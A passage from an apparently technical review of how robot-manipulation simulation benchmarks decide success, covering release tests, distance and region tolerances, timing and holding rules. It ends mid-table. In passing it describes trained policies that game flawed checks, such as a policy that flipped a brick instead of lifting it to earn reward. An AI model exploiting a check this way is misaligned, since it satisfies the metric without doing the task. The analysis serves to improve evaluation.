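Reading the command accounts for 15 of the 31 defects that Song and colleagues confirmed in RoboTwin 2.0's checks, more than any other cause. Nine are phantom successes and six are silent failures. The researchers demonstrated these defects with constructed scenes, so the counts don't measure how often a policy runs into them.

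### Ten successes with the object still in the hand

In ten of the RoboTwin 2.0 defects, the check records a success while the robot is still holding the object. Eight of these occur because the check reads the command. The other two are in "place bread skillet" and "put bottles dustbin", whose checks have no release condition.

Song and colleagues kept the ten test programs running after success was recorded, with the gripper still commanded to open. All ten objects ended in the right place. Most dropped a few centimetres into a slot or onto a plate or mat. When the task was to pass an object from one hand to the other, the object stayed in the receiving hand.

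One can use this result to defend the check. Once the object is just above its target and the policy has commanded the hand to open, the policy has made every decision the task requires, and the object only has to fall into place. On this view, the check records the success a fraction of a second early, but a later check would have given the same result.

The check is open to criticism because the instruction was to place the object, and the robot had not done so when the check recorded a success. The follow-up shows only what happens if the arm stays in position and the command stays open. A trained policy might close the hand again, or pull the arm away before the fingers have cleared the object. The drops were also short. An object released 21 cm above a stand falls for about 0.2 seconds and lands at 2 metres per second, fast enough to bounce off. In the two tasks without a release condition,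 the policy can also receive credit before it shows any sign of letting go.

The benchmark stops an episode at the first success, so the recording cannot show whether the policy would have gone on to release the bread or held it over the skillet until time ran out. Two policies that behave identically up to that step produce identical recordings, even if only one of them would have released the bread.

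When Song and colleagues rescored trained policies, they ran episodes past the point where the original check would have ended them. Their repaired checks treat an object as released once the gripper no longer exerts force on it, so a policy that let go late kept its success. Of the 205 verdicts that changed across five policies, only 15 were successes lost because the original check had relied on a command: 7 for π0.5, 5 for Evo-1, 3 for X-VLA and none for the other two. If policies often stopped with the object still in the gripper, this number should be much larger. In most episodes, then, the original check seems to have given credit early for a release that did follow, though showing this took a second check and a longer run.

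Some of those 15 may also involve a grasp instead of a release. In one episode, the instruction was to hold a roller with both grippers, but π0.5 held it with one and the original check still passed. A check that only tests whether the gripper was commanded to close can also pass when the gripper is empty.

### Objects that stick to an open gripper

Using the measured position of the fingers instead of the command would fix the timing, since the check would pass only after the hand had opened. It would still count an open hand as a release, but Zhou and colleagues found objects on RoboLab that stayed stuck to the gripper after it had opened.

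A release test based on the command or the finger positions would count such an object as released. If the arm was holding it near the target, the check could record a placement that never happened. If the arm moved away with the object, the policy would be marked as failing because of an error in the simulated physics. A contact force test could detect that the gripper and object were still pressing on each other, but not whether the policy or the simulator was at fault.

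A safer test checks what is carrying the object now. *Support2Sim* (Chopra, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a simulated scene from a photograph and distinguishes objects that merely touch from objects that carry each other's weight. To decide whether a bowl supports a spoon, for example, its search measures the fraction of a simulation's final second in which the two are in contact with a force between them. For policies trained in the reconstructed scenes, an episode counted as a success only if the policy released the object, left it stable and placed it without disturbing its neighbours. The policies succeeded in 91% of episodes.

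### Holding on while the robot moves

For picking tasks, newer checks require the robot to keep the object both grasped and lifted for some time. The height condition rules out the box pinned to the table, and the grasp condition rules out a cube that has bounced into the air. If both conditions hold for long enough, the robot is almost certainly carrying the object, because nothing else is there to support it. *RoboMorpher*'s two-armed lifting check works this way, although it requires only 0.06 seconds.

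*HANDFUL* (Foong, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires a much longer hold. A four-fingered robot hand grasps a block and must then do a second task without dropping it, such as pressing a button, opening a drawer or lifting another object. An episode succeeds only if, at the last time step, the block is still in a stable grasp and the second goal is met. In the two-object task, policies that learned to keep some fingers free for the second object succeeded in 77% of simulated episodes, while policies that used all four fingers on the block never succeeded.

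In 75 trials on a real hand across five tasks, the robot completed the second action 61 times, but in 27 of those it had dropped the block. Checking only the button, the drawer or the second object would have given a success rate of 81%. Also requiring the robot to be holding the block lowers the rate to 45%.

Checking for a hold only at the last step can miss an earlier drop, since a robot that drops an object and picks it up again ends in the same state as one that never let go. Shukla and colleagues therefore log contact, grasp, drop and success as separate events, in the order they occur. Their strictest category for picking requires a contact, a grasp and a success, and excludes any episode with a drop or with more than 5,000 N of accumulated collision force on the robot.

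## Distance, height and region tests

A robot can grip an object firmly and still carry it to the wrong place, so most checks also test where the object is. If (*x*, *y*, *z*) is the object's centre and *z* points up, the common position predicates look like this:

```
distance:  √((x − gx)² + (y − gy)² + (z − gz)²) ≤ ε       goal at (gx, gy, gz)

height:    z > h       or       z − (z at the start) > h

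region:    |x − cx| < a  and  |y − cy| < b  and  |z − cz| < c        a box
           √((x − cx)² + (y − cy)²) < r  and  bottom < z < top       a cylinder
```

### A sphere around the goal

The distance test is usually written ‖*o* − *g*‖ ≤ ε, where *o* is the object's position, *g* is the goal, ‖*o* − *g*‖ is the straight-line distance between them, and ε (epsilon) is the tolerance. Its acceptance region is a sphere of radius ε around the goal.

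*Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of 50 tasks for one arm, uses this formula to define success in most tasks and gives 5 cm as an example tolerance. It calls the target a "goal pose", but *o* and *g* are only positions, without the orientation a pose normally includes. *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the Fetch tasks, in which an arm reaches for a point or pushes, slides or lifts an object to one. These tasks also use a 5 cm tolerance. The policy observes the object's rotation and velocity, but the goal has only three coordinates.

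Later work kept the Fetch tolerance of 0.05 metres. *How Far I'll Go* (2022) writes the condition as "at most 0.05" and *Variable-Agnostic Causal Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) as "less than 0.05", which makes no practical difference. The tolerance changes with the scale of the task. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists 5 cm for moving objects with an arm, 0.5 m for an ant-like robot in a maze and 2 m for a spiral maze.

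A 5 cm tolerance is loose for small objects. A 4 cm cube that stops 4.9 cm to one side of its goal passes, although it covers none of the space it should occupy. Some goals in the Fetch pick-and-place task are in the air. If the goal is 4 cm above the cube's resting position, a robot can pass by pushing the cube along the table until it is under the goal.

Some benchmarks measure only horizontal distance, so the test ignores height. RoboTwin 2.0's "place object stand" could therefore accept a computer mouse held high above the stand. Others limit each coordinate separately, so the allowed distance depends on direction. With a limit of 25 mm on each of two coordinates, an object 35 mm away along the diagonal passes, but one 26 mm away along an axis fails.

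### Heights and regions

A height test can use a fixed height or the object's rise from its starting point. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (Yu, Huey and colleagues, 2026) uses both to train a many-fingered hand in simulation. A bottle has to reach 25 cm, a lift of about 14 cm, since it starts at about 11 cm. A credit card has to rise 18 cm from where it lay on a shelf. The shelf's height varies by up to 4 cm between episodes, so with a fixed threshold the required lift would vary by the same amount.

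Their tests for "inside" use the two common shapes, a box and a cylinder. A ball counts as in a toy goal when its centre is within a box that is 14 cm by 6 cm and 7 cm high and moves with the goal. A ping-pong ball counts as in a cup when its centre is within 5 cm of the cup's axis and within the cup's 12 cm height.

Whether such a region is correct depends on the size of both objects. A ping-pong ball has a radius of 2 cm, so if it lies on the table against the outside of the cup, its centre is 2 cm further from the axis than the cup's outer wall. The cylinder therefore excludes this ball only if the cup's outer radius is more than 3 cm, and the same code would give false successes with a narrow glass.

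### What a position leaves out

Describing the state of a rigid object takes twelve numbers: three for position, three for orientation, three for velocity and three for rotation speed. A distance test uses the three position numbers, and a height test uses one of them. Neither test uses information about other objects or earlier events.

A test that doesn't check orientation will pass a mug placed upside down at the goal. If it doesn't check support, an object can pass while hanging from the gripper or falling, and if it doesn't check velocity, an object can pass while moving through the goal. For example, an object sliding at 1 metre per second through the middle of a sphere with a 5 cm radius is inside it for a tenth of a second, long enough for two or three checks at the Fetch tasks' rate of 25 actions per second.

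An object's position also doesn't show how it got there. In *Faster and Better?*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found an example in RoboTwin's "put bottles dustbin" task, which instructs the robot to pick up a bottle and drop it into a bin. They compared the π0.5 policy with versions of it that use shortcuts to compute actions faster. One fast version knocked the bottle off the table without ever grasping it, and the bottle rolled into the region that counts as the bin.

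To exclude such cases, the researchers required the gripper to have been directly above the bin region at some point in the 250 milliseconds before the bottle entered it. They chose this window by measuring how long bottles take to fall in from up to 30 cm above the tabletop. The fast version's success rate fell from 28% to 22%, while the original policy's stayed at 24%.

A region test can have the same problem when the object is supposed to leave the region. The check for the "select drink" task in the VLABench benchmark passes once the requested drink is out of the fridge, even if the robot has dropped it. When Chen and colleagues required a controlled removal, the original policy's success rate fell from 35% to 31%, and that of a fast version called ProbeFlow fell from 19% to 9%.

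Whether the test should consider how a bottle got into the bin depends on the instruction. If the instruction were only to get the bottles into the bin, a bottle that rolled in would satisfy it, and the extra condition would create silent failures. RoboTwin instructs the robot to pick the bottle up, so the stricter test is justified.

Combining several position tests can recover some of the missing information. *Video2Sim2Real* (Oiu, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a method for learning hand skills from a human video, counts an object as placed if it has risen more than 5 cm from its start, ends within 7 cm of its target position and is no higher above the target than its own height plus 1 cm. The hand must also press on it with less than 0.1 N. The rise requirement excludes an object that the hand only pushed along the table, and the height limit excludes one that is still well above the target.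 For pushing tasks, the paper also tests orientation, but allows an error of up to 60°.

### A block that passes without leaving the table

A height test works for a ball, whose centre rises only if the ball leaves the table, but it can pass a long object that has only been tipped on end. For example, suppose the centre of a 4 × 4 × 10 cm block must be more than 4 cm above the table. The centre is at 2 cm when the block lies flat and at 5 cm when it stands on end, so the upright block passes with its full weight still on the table.

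The robot doesn't even have to stand it up. If the block pivots on one of its short edges until its long side is at an angle θ to the table, the height of its centre in centimetres is

5 × sin θ + 2 × cos θ.

This exceeds 4 cm once θ is more than about 26°. Raising one end of the block by 4.4 cm is enough.

A higher threshold can solve the problem. While an object touches the table, its centre can be no higher than the distance from the centre to the object's farthest point. For this block, that distance is √(2² + 2² + 5²) = 5.74 cm, so tipping it cannot meet a threshold above that. A 4 cm threshold is safe for a 4 cm cube, whose limit is 3.46 cm, but it would accept a 5 cm cube balanced on its corner, with its centre at 4.33 cm.

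The limit also applies to tests of how far an object has risen. When a bottle 20 cm tall and 6 cm wide lies on its side, its centre is 3 cm high. Standing it up raises the centre to 10 cm, and this 7 cm rise would pass the 5 cm test in *Video2Sim2Real*.

Programmers can also change what they measure. One option is to require the block's lowest point to be above the table. The code has to find that point again at every check, because it changes as the block turns. In 2017, a policy rewarded for the height of a brick's underside learned to flip the brick over instead of lifting it. Other options are to require that the block isn't touching the table, or to combine the height test with a grasp test. Each rules out different states:

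| State of the block | Centre above 4 cm | Lowest point above 2 cm | No contact with table | Centre above 4 cm, and grasped | Lowest point above 2 cm, and grasped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing on end, not held | passes | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| One end held up at 30°, the other on the table | passes | fails | fails | passes | fails |
| Lying on a book 3 cm thick, not held | passes | passes | passes | fails | fails |
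| Bounced 3 cm into the air | passes | passes | passes | fails | fails |
| Carried 5 cm above the table | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |

The case in the second row passes the common test that combines height and grasp. The gripper is holding the block and the block's centre is above 4 cm, but the table carries part of the weight. Requiring the robot to hold the position for longer doesn't help, since it can keep the block tilted indefinitely.

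Requiring a grasp and that the block's lowest point be clear of the table excludes all four incorrect states. But a block that the robot had dragged onto the book without letting go would still pass. With RoboTwin 2.0's contact margins, the loosest contact predicate would register contact with the table until the block had risen 2 cm.

### Straws, colanders and mugs

Regions for "inside" and "under" cause most of the known errors of this kind. Song and colleagues searched for them with SimAudit, a program in which a language model compares a task's instruction with its success check, then builds scenes where the two might disagree. They call a defect "loose geometry" if the check's region or threshold is too large. They found ten such defects, all phantom successes. Eight are in RoboCasa365, the 2026 version of the RoboCasa kitchen benchmark, and two are in RoboDojo.

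Many of RoboCasa365's defects come from tests that use only contact and horizontal distance. One check counts a straw lying across the rim of a cup as inside it, because the straw touches the cup and the straw's centre is above the cup's centre.

Requiring the straw's centre to be below the rim doesn't fix the test. Suppose the cup is 8 cm deep and 6 cm wide, and the straw is 21 cm long. When the straw is in the cup, its centre is between 8.4 cm high, if it leans as far as it can, and 10.5 cm high, if it is upright. When it lies across the rim, its centre is about 8.3 cm high. The correctly placed straw has the higher centre, so any upper limit on the centre's height that accepts it also accepts the misplaced one. The height of the straw's lowest point does separate the two cases, because that point is near the bottom of the cup when the straw is inside and at the rim when the straw lies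 across it.

Another check counts fruit as being inside a colander even when the colander has tipped over and the fruit is beside it. Suppose the colander is 24 cm across and 10 cm deep, and the fruit is a plum 5 cm wide. The tolerance has to be at least 9.5 cm, or a plum inside the colander near its edge would fail. When the colander is on its side, a plum touching the outside of its base is only 7.5 cm from the colander's middle. The plum passes because it is within the tolerance and touching the colander.

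A region that turns with the container would exclude this plum. The code subtracts the container's position from the object's, rotates the result into the container's coordinates and applies the box test there. But if the colander is upside down with the plum underneath, the plum is still within the colander's box, so the code must also check that the container is upright.

The third case is a mug that is upside down under the spout of a coffee machine, which the check accepts as ready for coffee. The mug's position is correct, so a smaller tolerance wouldn't help. The check also needs to limit tilt, for example by requiring the mug to be within 20° of upright. It should accept any handle direction, because the direction doesn't affect whether coffee goes in, and requiring one that the instruction doesn't state would fail correct placements.

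### One tolerance for many tasks

These errors spread because programmers call the same helper function, such as "is this object in that container", from many success checks. Song and colleagues traced many of RoboCasa365's defects to shared placement helpers. Every task that calls a helper uses its tolerance, and a horizontal distance that suits a colander can be far too large for a cup.

Song and colleagues count a flaw shared by several tasks once for each task, so the eight loose-geometry defects could come from fewer than eight mistakes in the code. The count also doesn't measure how often a trained policy benefits from these defects. On 13 RoboCasa365 tasks with known defects, repairing every kind of defect changed between 1.5% and 6.1% of the verdicts for four policies and none for two others, so loose geometry can account for at most that much.

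A shared helper is also easier to repair, since one correction fixes every task that uses it. But the correction changes what counts as success in those tasks, so results from before and after it are no longer comparable. Meta-World had this problem with a different shared component, the reward functions used in training. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) reports that these had been replaced without documentation, and that papers then compared results from both versions. The learning algorithm PaCo reached a success rate of 26% on ten tasks with the old rewards and 74% with the new ones. The repaired release lets users choose either version, and a benchmark could offer the same choice for its tolerances.

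### A threshold that decides the winner

Even if the region has the right shape, its size can determine which policy scores higher. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this with RoboTwin's "scan object", in which the robot has to line up a scanner with an object. The check limits the distance between them along the scanner's axis to 70 mm and the sideways error to a tolerance *e*. The researchers kept the first limit and varied the second:

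| Sideways tolerance | Original π0.5 | ProbeFlow |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mm | 31% | 36% |
| 50 mm | 58% | 50% |

ProbeFlow makes π0.5 about 1.5 times as fast by skipping some of the calculations that refine its actions. It only approximates the original policy, so a higher success rate is surprising. The released check gives the same scores as the 25 mm row, so its tolerance is presumably 25 mm. At 50 mm, the original policy's success rate is 8 percentage points higher than ProbeFlow's.

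The reversal happens because more of the original policy's episodes come within 50 mm but not within 25 mm. Loosening the threshold from 25 to 50 mm raises its success rate by 27 points, compared with 14 for ProbeFlow. ProbeFlow has more episodes that come within 25 mm, but also more that never come within 50 mm.

Changing the tolerance can reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose, as an extreme case, that policy A always misses by 30 to 40 mm, while policy B's errors are spread evenly from 0 to 80 mm. With a tolerance of 25 mm, A never succeeds and B succeeds 31% of the time. With 50 mm, A always succeeds and B succeeds 63% of the time. B scores higher at the tighter tolerance because it is sometimes more accurate, and A scores higher at the looser one because it is more consistent.

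Chen and colleagues also measured the spread of another fast version, DP-Cache-Fast. Its variance was 11.8 times the original policy's along the scanner's axis and 4.5 times sideways. These figures come from a single episode for each policy, so they illustrate the explanation but don't establish it.

The two leads are also less certain than they look in the table. All the percentages are whole numbers, which is consistent with 100 episodes per policy. With that many, the standard error of the gap between two policies is about 7 points, so neither the 5-point nor the 8-point lead is clearly more than chance. The researchers also looked for tasks on which a fast version beat the original, which makes a lucky lead at 25 mm more likely. There is somewhat better evidence that the two policies' errors are spread differently, because the difference between gains of 27 and 14 points is a little over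 twice its standard error.

### Success as a curve

A benchmark can avoid choosing a single tolerance by reporting the success rate for all of them. Chen and colleagues did this by recording the smallest tolerance with which each episode would have passed, considering only moments when all the other conditions were true. For any tolerance *e*, the success rate is then

*S*(*e*) = share of episodes whose smallest required tolerance is less than *e*.

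The whole curve comes from one set of episodes, so it takes almost no extra work. If one policy's curve is higher everywhere, that policy is ahead at every tolerance, but if the curves cross, as they do for "scan object", the ranking depends on the tolerance. The curve can be reduced to a single number by taking the area between it and the 100% line, up to some maximum tolerance. This area equals the average error, with errors above the maximum counted as the maximum.

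The method has two limits. The curve can extend below the benchmark's usual tolerance only if episodes continue after the usual check passes, because otherwise the robot has no chance to come closer. The curve also varies only the tolerance, so if the check has no condition on orientation or support, an upside-down mug counts as a success at every point on the curve.

### Loose or tight

One argument for a loose tolerance is that the instruction rarely specifies one. If a robot has to put a mug with a base 8 cm wide on a coaster 10 cm wide, the base is entirely on the coaster when the mug is no more than 1 cm off centre. The mug doesn't tip off until its centre passes the coaster's edge, at 5 cm. Between those limits, the base sticks out over the edge, and reasonable people would disagree about whether the robot had done the task. A tolerance of 1 cm would fail many placements that most people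 would accept.

A looser tolerance also makes reinforcement learning easier. In the Fetch tasks, the policy receives a reward of −1 at every step until it reaches the goal. Reducing the tolerance from 5 cm to 1 cm makes the volume of the goal sphere 125 times smaller, so a policy that is still moving at random would almost never reach it.

A loose tolerance gives full credit for near misses, but in some tasks a near miss is a failure. For example, a peg that is 1 cm from its hole has not been inserted. Small errors can add up over several steps. In a stack of three blocks, each block can be within tolerance of the one below while the whole stack is about to topple. A tight tolerance is also more useful for choosing demonstrations to imitate.

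Neither argument supports using 5 cm for every task. The coaster example suggests a better method, which is to use the objects' dimensions to find the largest error at which the task clearly succeeds and the smallest at which it clearly fails, and to set the tolerance between them. For the mug, that range is 1 to 5 cm. A peg 20 mm wide cannot be in a 22 mm hole if its sideways error is more than 1 mm.

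## Time: first success, final state and holding

A 12-second episode has 3,000 physics steps of 4 ms, and a success check can give a different answer at each of them. A benchmark therefore needs a timing rule to turn this series of true and false values into one verdict. If *C* stands for all the conditions of a check together, the three common rules are:

```
first success:   F C             C is true at some step
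final state:     C at the end    C is true at the last step
holding:         F G[0,T] C      from some step on, C stays true for a time T
```

The letters come from temporal logic, a notation for stating when a condition has to be true. F ("finally") means "at some moment" and G ("globally") means "at every moment". The brackets limit G to the next *T* seconds, where *T* is the holding time.

The first-success rule is the loosest, because any episode that passes either of the other rules also passes this one. A robot that holds a cube at its goal for two seconds and then drops it passes a one-second hold but fails the final-state rule. A cube that rolls into the goal just as time runs out passes the final-state rule but fails the hold.

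### Which benchmarks use which rule

RoboTwin 2.0 uses the first-success rule and ends the episode as soon as the test passes. LIBERO's rule amounts to the same thing. According to Wan and colleagues, the benchmark evaluates its predicate while the episode runs and reports the share of episodes that satisfy it. *HANDFUL* uses the final state to test whether a robot hand still holds its block.

According to ManiSkill's *Setup*, ManiSkill3's standard evaluation doesn't stop an episode at success. It logs both `success_once`, which is true if the task was successful at any point, and `success_at_end`, which is true if it was successful at the last step.

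Chopra and colleagues test whether the final state holds. In their placing tasks, the object must be at its goal and free of the gripper's finger pads for the whole final second. During that second, its position may vary by at most 5 mm horizontally and 3 mm vertically, and its tilt by at most 3°.

Published descriptions don't always specify whether a robot passes by meeting the success condition once, meeting it at the end of the episode, or holding it for a period. McLean and colleagues describe Meta-World's metric as the mean success rate across all evaluation tasks, which would fit any of these three rules.

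Tasks in which a robot hand rotates an object often report "consecutive successes", which usually means the number of target orientations reached in a row. Each time the hand turns the object to a target, it receives a new one, until it drops the object or time runs out. Despite its name, this measure is usually not a holding rule, because the hand need not stop at any target. Reaching the next target shows that the hand didn't drop the object after the previous one, but there is no such check after the last target.

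### A cube thrown through the goal

A cube thrown at 1 metre per second through the centre of a Fetch goal, which is 10 cm across, is inside for a tenth of a second, or 25 physics steps. It passes the first-success rule on the first of those steps. It fails the final-state rule unless the episode happens to end while the cube is inside. It also fails a one-second hold, which requires 250 consecutive steps. However, a hold only excludes this throw if it is longer than 25 steps, so the cube would pass a hold of 15 steps, the length used in *RoboMorpher*'s lifting check.

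Temporal logic can also measure by how much an episode passes or fails. Wan and colleagues describe a satisfaction margin, which is positive if the requirement is met and negative if it isn't. In this example, the margin is based on the cube's distance inside the boundary. Under the first-success rule, it is the highest value reached at any moment. The thrown cube passes through the centre, 5 cm inside the boundary, so its margin is 5 cm, the highest possible. Under a one-second hold, the margin is the lowest value within the best one-second window. If the cube keeps its speed, it is 50 cm from the centre at both ends of that window, so its margin is −45 cm.

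The first-success verdict also depends on how often the program runs the check. If a state lasts 20 ms, a check at every 4 ms physics step always catches it, but a check every 50 ms catches it only 40% of the time.

A speed condition can exclude moving objects if it measures the speed of the objects themselves. In ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.pick_cube*, the cube must be within 2.5 cm of the goal and the robot must be "static", meaning its joint velocity is below 0.2 radians per second. The check does not test the cube's speed or whether the robot is holding it, so a robot could throw the cube, stop, and pass while the cube flies through the goal.

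Even the robot does not have to be still. Its base is about 60 cm from the middle of the work area, so turning the base joint at just under 0.2 radians per second moves the hand at almost 12 cm per second. At that speed, the robot would carry the cube across the 5 cm goal in about 0.4 seconds and pass the test while still moving.

### A stack that falls after the verdict

An object can also be nearly motionless and about to fall. Suppose a robot stacks three blocks, each 5 cm wide, with each of the upper two offset from the one below by a distance *e* in the same direction. The top block can rest on the middle one as long as *e* is less than 2.5 cm. But the top two blocks together have their centre of mass 1.5 × *e* from the middle of the bottom block, so they tip off it once *e* exceeds about 1.7 cm. With offsets of 2 cm, a check that compares only neighbouring blocks would pass both pairs,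 even though the top two blocks would tip off the bottom one.

Song and colleagues produced this failure in RoboTwin's "stack blocks three" task. Each block was within tolerance of the one below, so the check passed at the first step and the benchmark recorded a success. Within 60 ms, or 15 physics steps, the stack was falling and the check no longer passed.

A speed limit on the blocks might not have helped, because a toppling object starts slowly. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.stack_cube* requires the upper of two cubes to be released, to move at no more than 1 cm per second and to turn at no more than 0.5 radians per second. For cubes 4 cm wide, its formula allows a horizontal offset of up to 33 mm, but the upper cube tips once the offset exceeds 20 mm. If the robot releases the cube at rest with an offset of 22 mm, the cube takes about 17 ms to reach the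 speed limits, and a check during that time counts it as stacked even though it is falling.

### What early termination removes

Ending an episode at the first success saves computing time, but the recording then doesn't show what would have happened next. Recordings of the toppling stack and of a stable one both end with three blocks on top of each other, so researchers who want to apply a stricter timing rule have to run the policy again, past the first success. SimAudit, the program that found the toppling stack, therefore takes pictures at the first success, after a short wait, and whenever the check's value changes.

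ManiSkill's evaluation records both `success_once` and `success_at_end`. The difference between them is the share of episodes in which the robot reached an accepted state but lost it by the end. But researchers may report only the higher number, `success_once`. In the documentation for RLinf, a framework for training robot policies, *Logs and Results* labels `success_once` the "task success rate".

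Stopping at the first success is defensible. Demonstrations often end when the task is complete, so a policy that imitates them has no examples of what to do next. If it puts a cup on a coaster and knocks it off ten seconds later, it arguably followed the instruction. Under the final-state rule, the result would depend on the time limit: the policy would succeed if the episode ended 5 seconds after it placed the cup, but fail if the episode ended 20 seconds after.

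A holding rule avoids most of this problem. The benchmark can stop the episode once the conditions have held for *T*, so later accidents don't count, but a stack that falls at once still fails. The final-second rule is more demanding, but policies can learn to meet it. Chopra and colleagues got a 91% success rate under it, with episodes of 24 to 38 seconds.

### Successes that do not last a second

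The repaired checks with which Song and colleagues rescored five policies also require the conditions to hold for one second. This requirement alone removed the following numbers of successes:

| Policy | Successes lost to the one-second rule | Approximate share of the policy's original successes |
|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 2 | 0.8% |
| LingBot-VLA 2.0 | 9 | 0.9% |
| Evo-1 | 13 | 1.8% |
| X-VLA | 11 | 1.7% |
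| π0.5 | 15 | 3.1% |

The shares follow from the published success rates and the number of episodes those rates imply. They are highest for π0.5, which also has the lowest success rate of the five policies. A policy that places objects less accurately would probably leave more of them close to falling, but five are too few to establish a pattern. In one typical case, a phone tips over within a second of being placed on its stand.

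These 50 episodes account for about a quarter of the 205 verdicts that the repaired checks changed on RoboTwin 2.0. Yet of the 31 defects Song and colleagues confirmed in the benchmark, they classified only one as a transient success, their term for a condition that holds only briefly while an object falls, slides or topples. This is probably because all tasks share the timing rule, which is separate from their individual checks. The rule can therefore affect any task in which an object can fall, even if the task's conditions are correct.

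### Readings that drop out

A hold can also fail a robot that has done everything right. Contact readings are sometimes unstable. When an object rests on a surface, the simulated contact force can vanish for a step and come back, even though the object hasn't visibly moved. If a contact reading drops out in 1% of steps, independently each time, the chance that it survives 250 steps is

0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08.

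An object that rests perfectly still for one second therefore has only an 8% chance of passing a strict one-second hold.

The robot can get more than one chance, because the count starts again after each drop-out. If *p* is the chance that the reading is correct at any step, the average number of steps until the first unbroken run of *n* is

(1/*p*ⁿ − 1) / (1 − *p*).

With *n* = 250, this gives:

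| Share of steps that drop out | Chance of passing in the first second | Average wait for an unbroken second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 78% | 1.1 seconds |
| 1% | 8% | 4.5 seconds |
| 2% | 0.6% | 31 seconds |
| 5% | practically zero | 8 hours |

At 1%, an undisturbed object will usually pass the check if the episode has ten seconds left, but not if it has only two. At 5%, the object will almost never pass.

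Real drop-outs probably come in clusters, for instance when an object rocks slightly. If the same 1% comes in clusters of five steps, a cluster occurs only once every two seconds on average, and the chance of getting through one second without a drop-out rises to about 60%. Clustering makes a strict hold easier to pass, but it also produces longer gaps.

The simplest remedy is to let the counter ignore short gaps:

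```
held = 0
gap  = 0
at every physics step:
    if the conditions are true:
        held = held + 1
        gap  = 0
    otherwise:
        gap = gap + 1
        if gap > 2:
            held = 0
    success = (held has reached 250)
```

This counter resets only after three false steps in a row. If drop-outs occur independently at 1% of steps, a reset happens in about one hold in 4,000. Ignoring two false steps is also physically safe, because an object starting from rest falls only 0.3 mm in 8 ms. But the counter would accept an object that made contact only at every third step, so it should also limit the total number of false steps.

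Another option is to require the conditions to hold in, say, 95% of the steps. This also passes nearly every resting object, but the 12 steps in which the conditions may fail could be consecutive, and an object can fall more than 1 cm in that time.

A check can also use quantities that don't flicker, such as an object's position. Position can't jump away and back within a few steps as a contact reading can, so Chopra and colleagues' limits on how far the object moves need no allowance for gaps. They also average the object's speed over 0.2 seconds before comparing it with a limit of 5 cm per second. Speeds at a single step can be as unreliable as contact readings. According to a comment in ManiSkill's stacking code, the cube's reported rotation speed is rather high in simulations run on a graphics processor, although the cube isn't really rotating.

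Drop-outs don't seem to cause much trouble in Song and colleagues' repaired checks. With the one-second hold, these checks accepted 1,233 episodes by the scripted expert. If a strict hold regularly failed objects at rest, the expert would have failed too.

### Choosing the holding time

The benchmark's designers have to choose *T* because an instruction such as "stack the blocks" doesn't specify how long the stack must stand. *RoboMorpher* uses 0.06 seconds, while Song and colleagues use one second. Chopra and colleagues also use one second, for placing and for a separate lifting test in which the object's lowest point must stay at least 5 cm above its starting support.

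Physics offers some guidance, because *T* should be longer than the time an unstable object needs to fall. An object dropped from 20 cm lands after 0.2 seconds. Toppling can take longer, since an object released close to its balance point hardly moves at first. For a bottle 20 cm tall and 6 cm wide, tipping over its bottom edge, the angle from the balance point grows roughly as

θ(*t*) = θ₀ × cosh(*t* / 0.12 s),

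where θ₀ is the angle at release. A bottle released 1° past the balance point is 10° past it after 0.36 seconds. Starting from 0.1° takes 0.63 seconds, and starting from 0.01° takes 0.91 seconds. Each tenfold improvement in balance buys the bottle only another 0.27 seconds, so a one-second hold catches almost every bottle that is going to fall.

A one-second hold is less useful for excluding objects that move slowly. A ball rolling at 2 cm per second takes five seconds to cross a region 10 cm wide, so it can pass the test without coming to rest. Making *T* longer than five seconds would exclude the ball, but limiting how far it can move during the hold would exclude it with a shorter hold.

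A long hold also uses up part of the time limit. Hugging Face's *RoboTwin 2.0*, a guide to running the benchmark with the company's LeRobot software, gives a default limit of 300 steps at 25 per second, or 12 seconds. If the test requires a one-second hold, a robot that finishes a stable stack after 11.5 seconds runs out of time, and the test silently records a failure. The program can avoid this by letting a hold that has already begun continue past the limit.

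### Tasks that last only a moment

Some tasks involve only a brief contact and leave no state for the robot to hold. The RoboTwin tasks that Hugging Face lists include ringing a bell, pressing an alarm clock and hitting a block with a hammer. Requiring the gripper to press the bell for one second would fail a robot that tapped it normally, and a robot that kept the hammer on the block for a second would probably be pressing the block rather than striking it.

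The first-success rule is right for momentary events such as a press or a hammer blow. The code can set a flag when the event happens and leave it set for the rest of the episode. If the task also has a lasting requirement, such as putting the hammer down afterwards, the code can check that this condition holds for a set time and combine the result with the flag.

A check for a brief contact must run often enough to catch it. If the hammer touches the block for 8 ms, a check that runs at every 4 ms physics step will detect the contact, but one that runs only once per action, 25 times a second, will miss it 80% of the time. The contact predicate also has to be more reliable, because a single false reading is enough to record a success. Requiring a minimum force can give some of the protection against false readings that a holding time gives in other tasks.

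Some brief actions leave a lasting result. A switch stays on after a robot flips it, so the check can test the switch's position and require the switch to stay on. Shaking a bottle is a repeated motion that leaves no lasting result, so the check has to track the bottle's motion over time, for example by counting how often the bottle changes direction.

### What a hold leaves out

A holding requirement repeats the same test many times, so it doesn't check anything the test leaves out. The test for "place bread skillet" doesn't require the robot to let go of the bread, so a robot could grip the bread over the skillet for ten seconds and pass. The upside-down mug and the bottle that rolled into the bin also pass, however long the required hold, because the mug stays under the coffee machine and the bottle stays in the bin.

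## Conditions the instruction does not match

A success check can measure everything correctly and still test for something the instruction doesn't ask for. In RoboTwin 2.0's "move stapler pad" task, the robot has to put a stapler on a mat. In one episode that Song and colleagues recorded, π0.5 put the stapler on the mat and let go, but the benchmark counted the attempt as a failure because the stapler was turned by 5°. The simulator measured the angle correctly, but the instruction doesn't specify one.

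### Three versions of one task

"The task" can mean the instruction that the policy receives, the demonstrations from which it learned, or what the designers had in mind when they wrote the check. Usually these agree. Chen and colleagues found tasks in which they conflict:

| Task | Instruction | Demonstrations | What the check tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handover Block (RoboTwin) | Grab the red block with the left arm | The left arm passes the block to the right arm, which puts it on a pad | Block on the pad, right gripper open |
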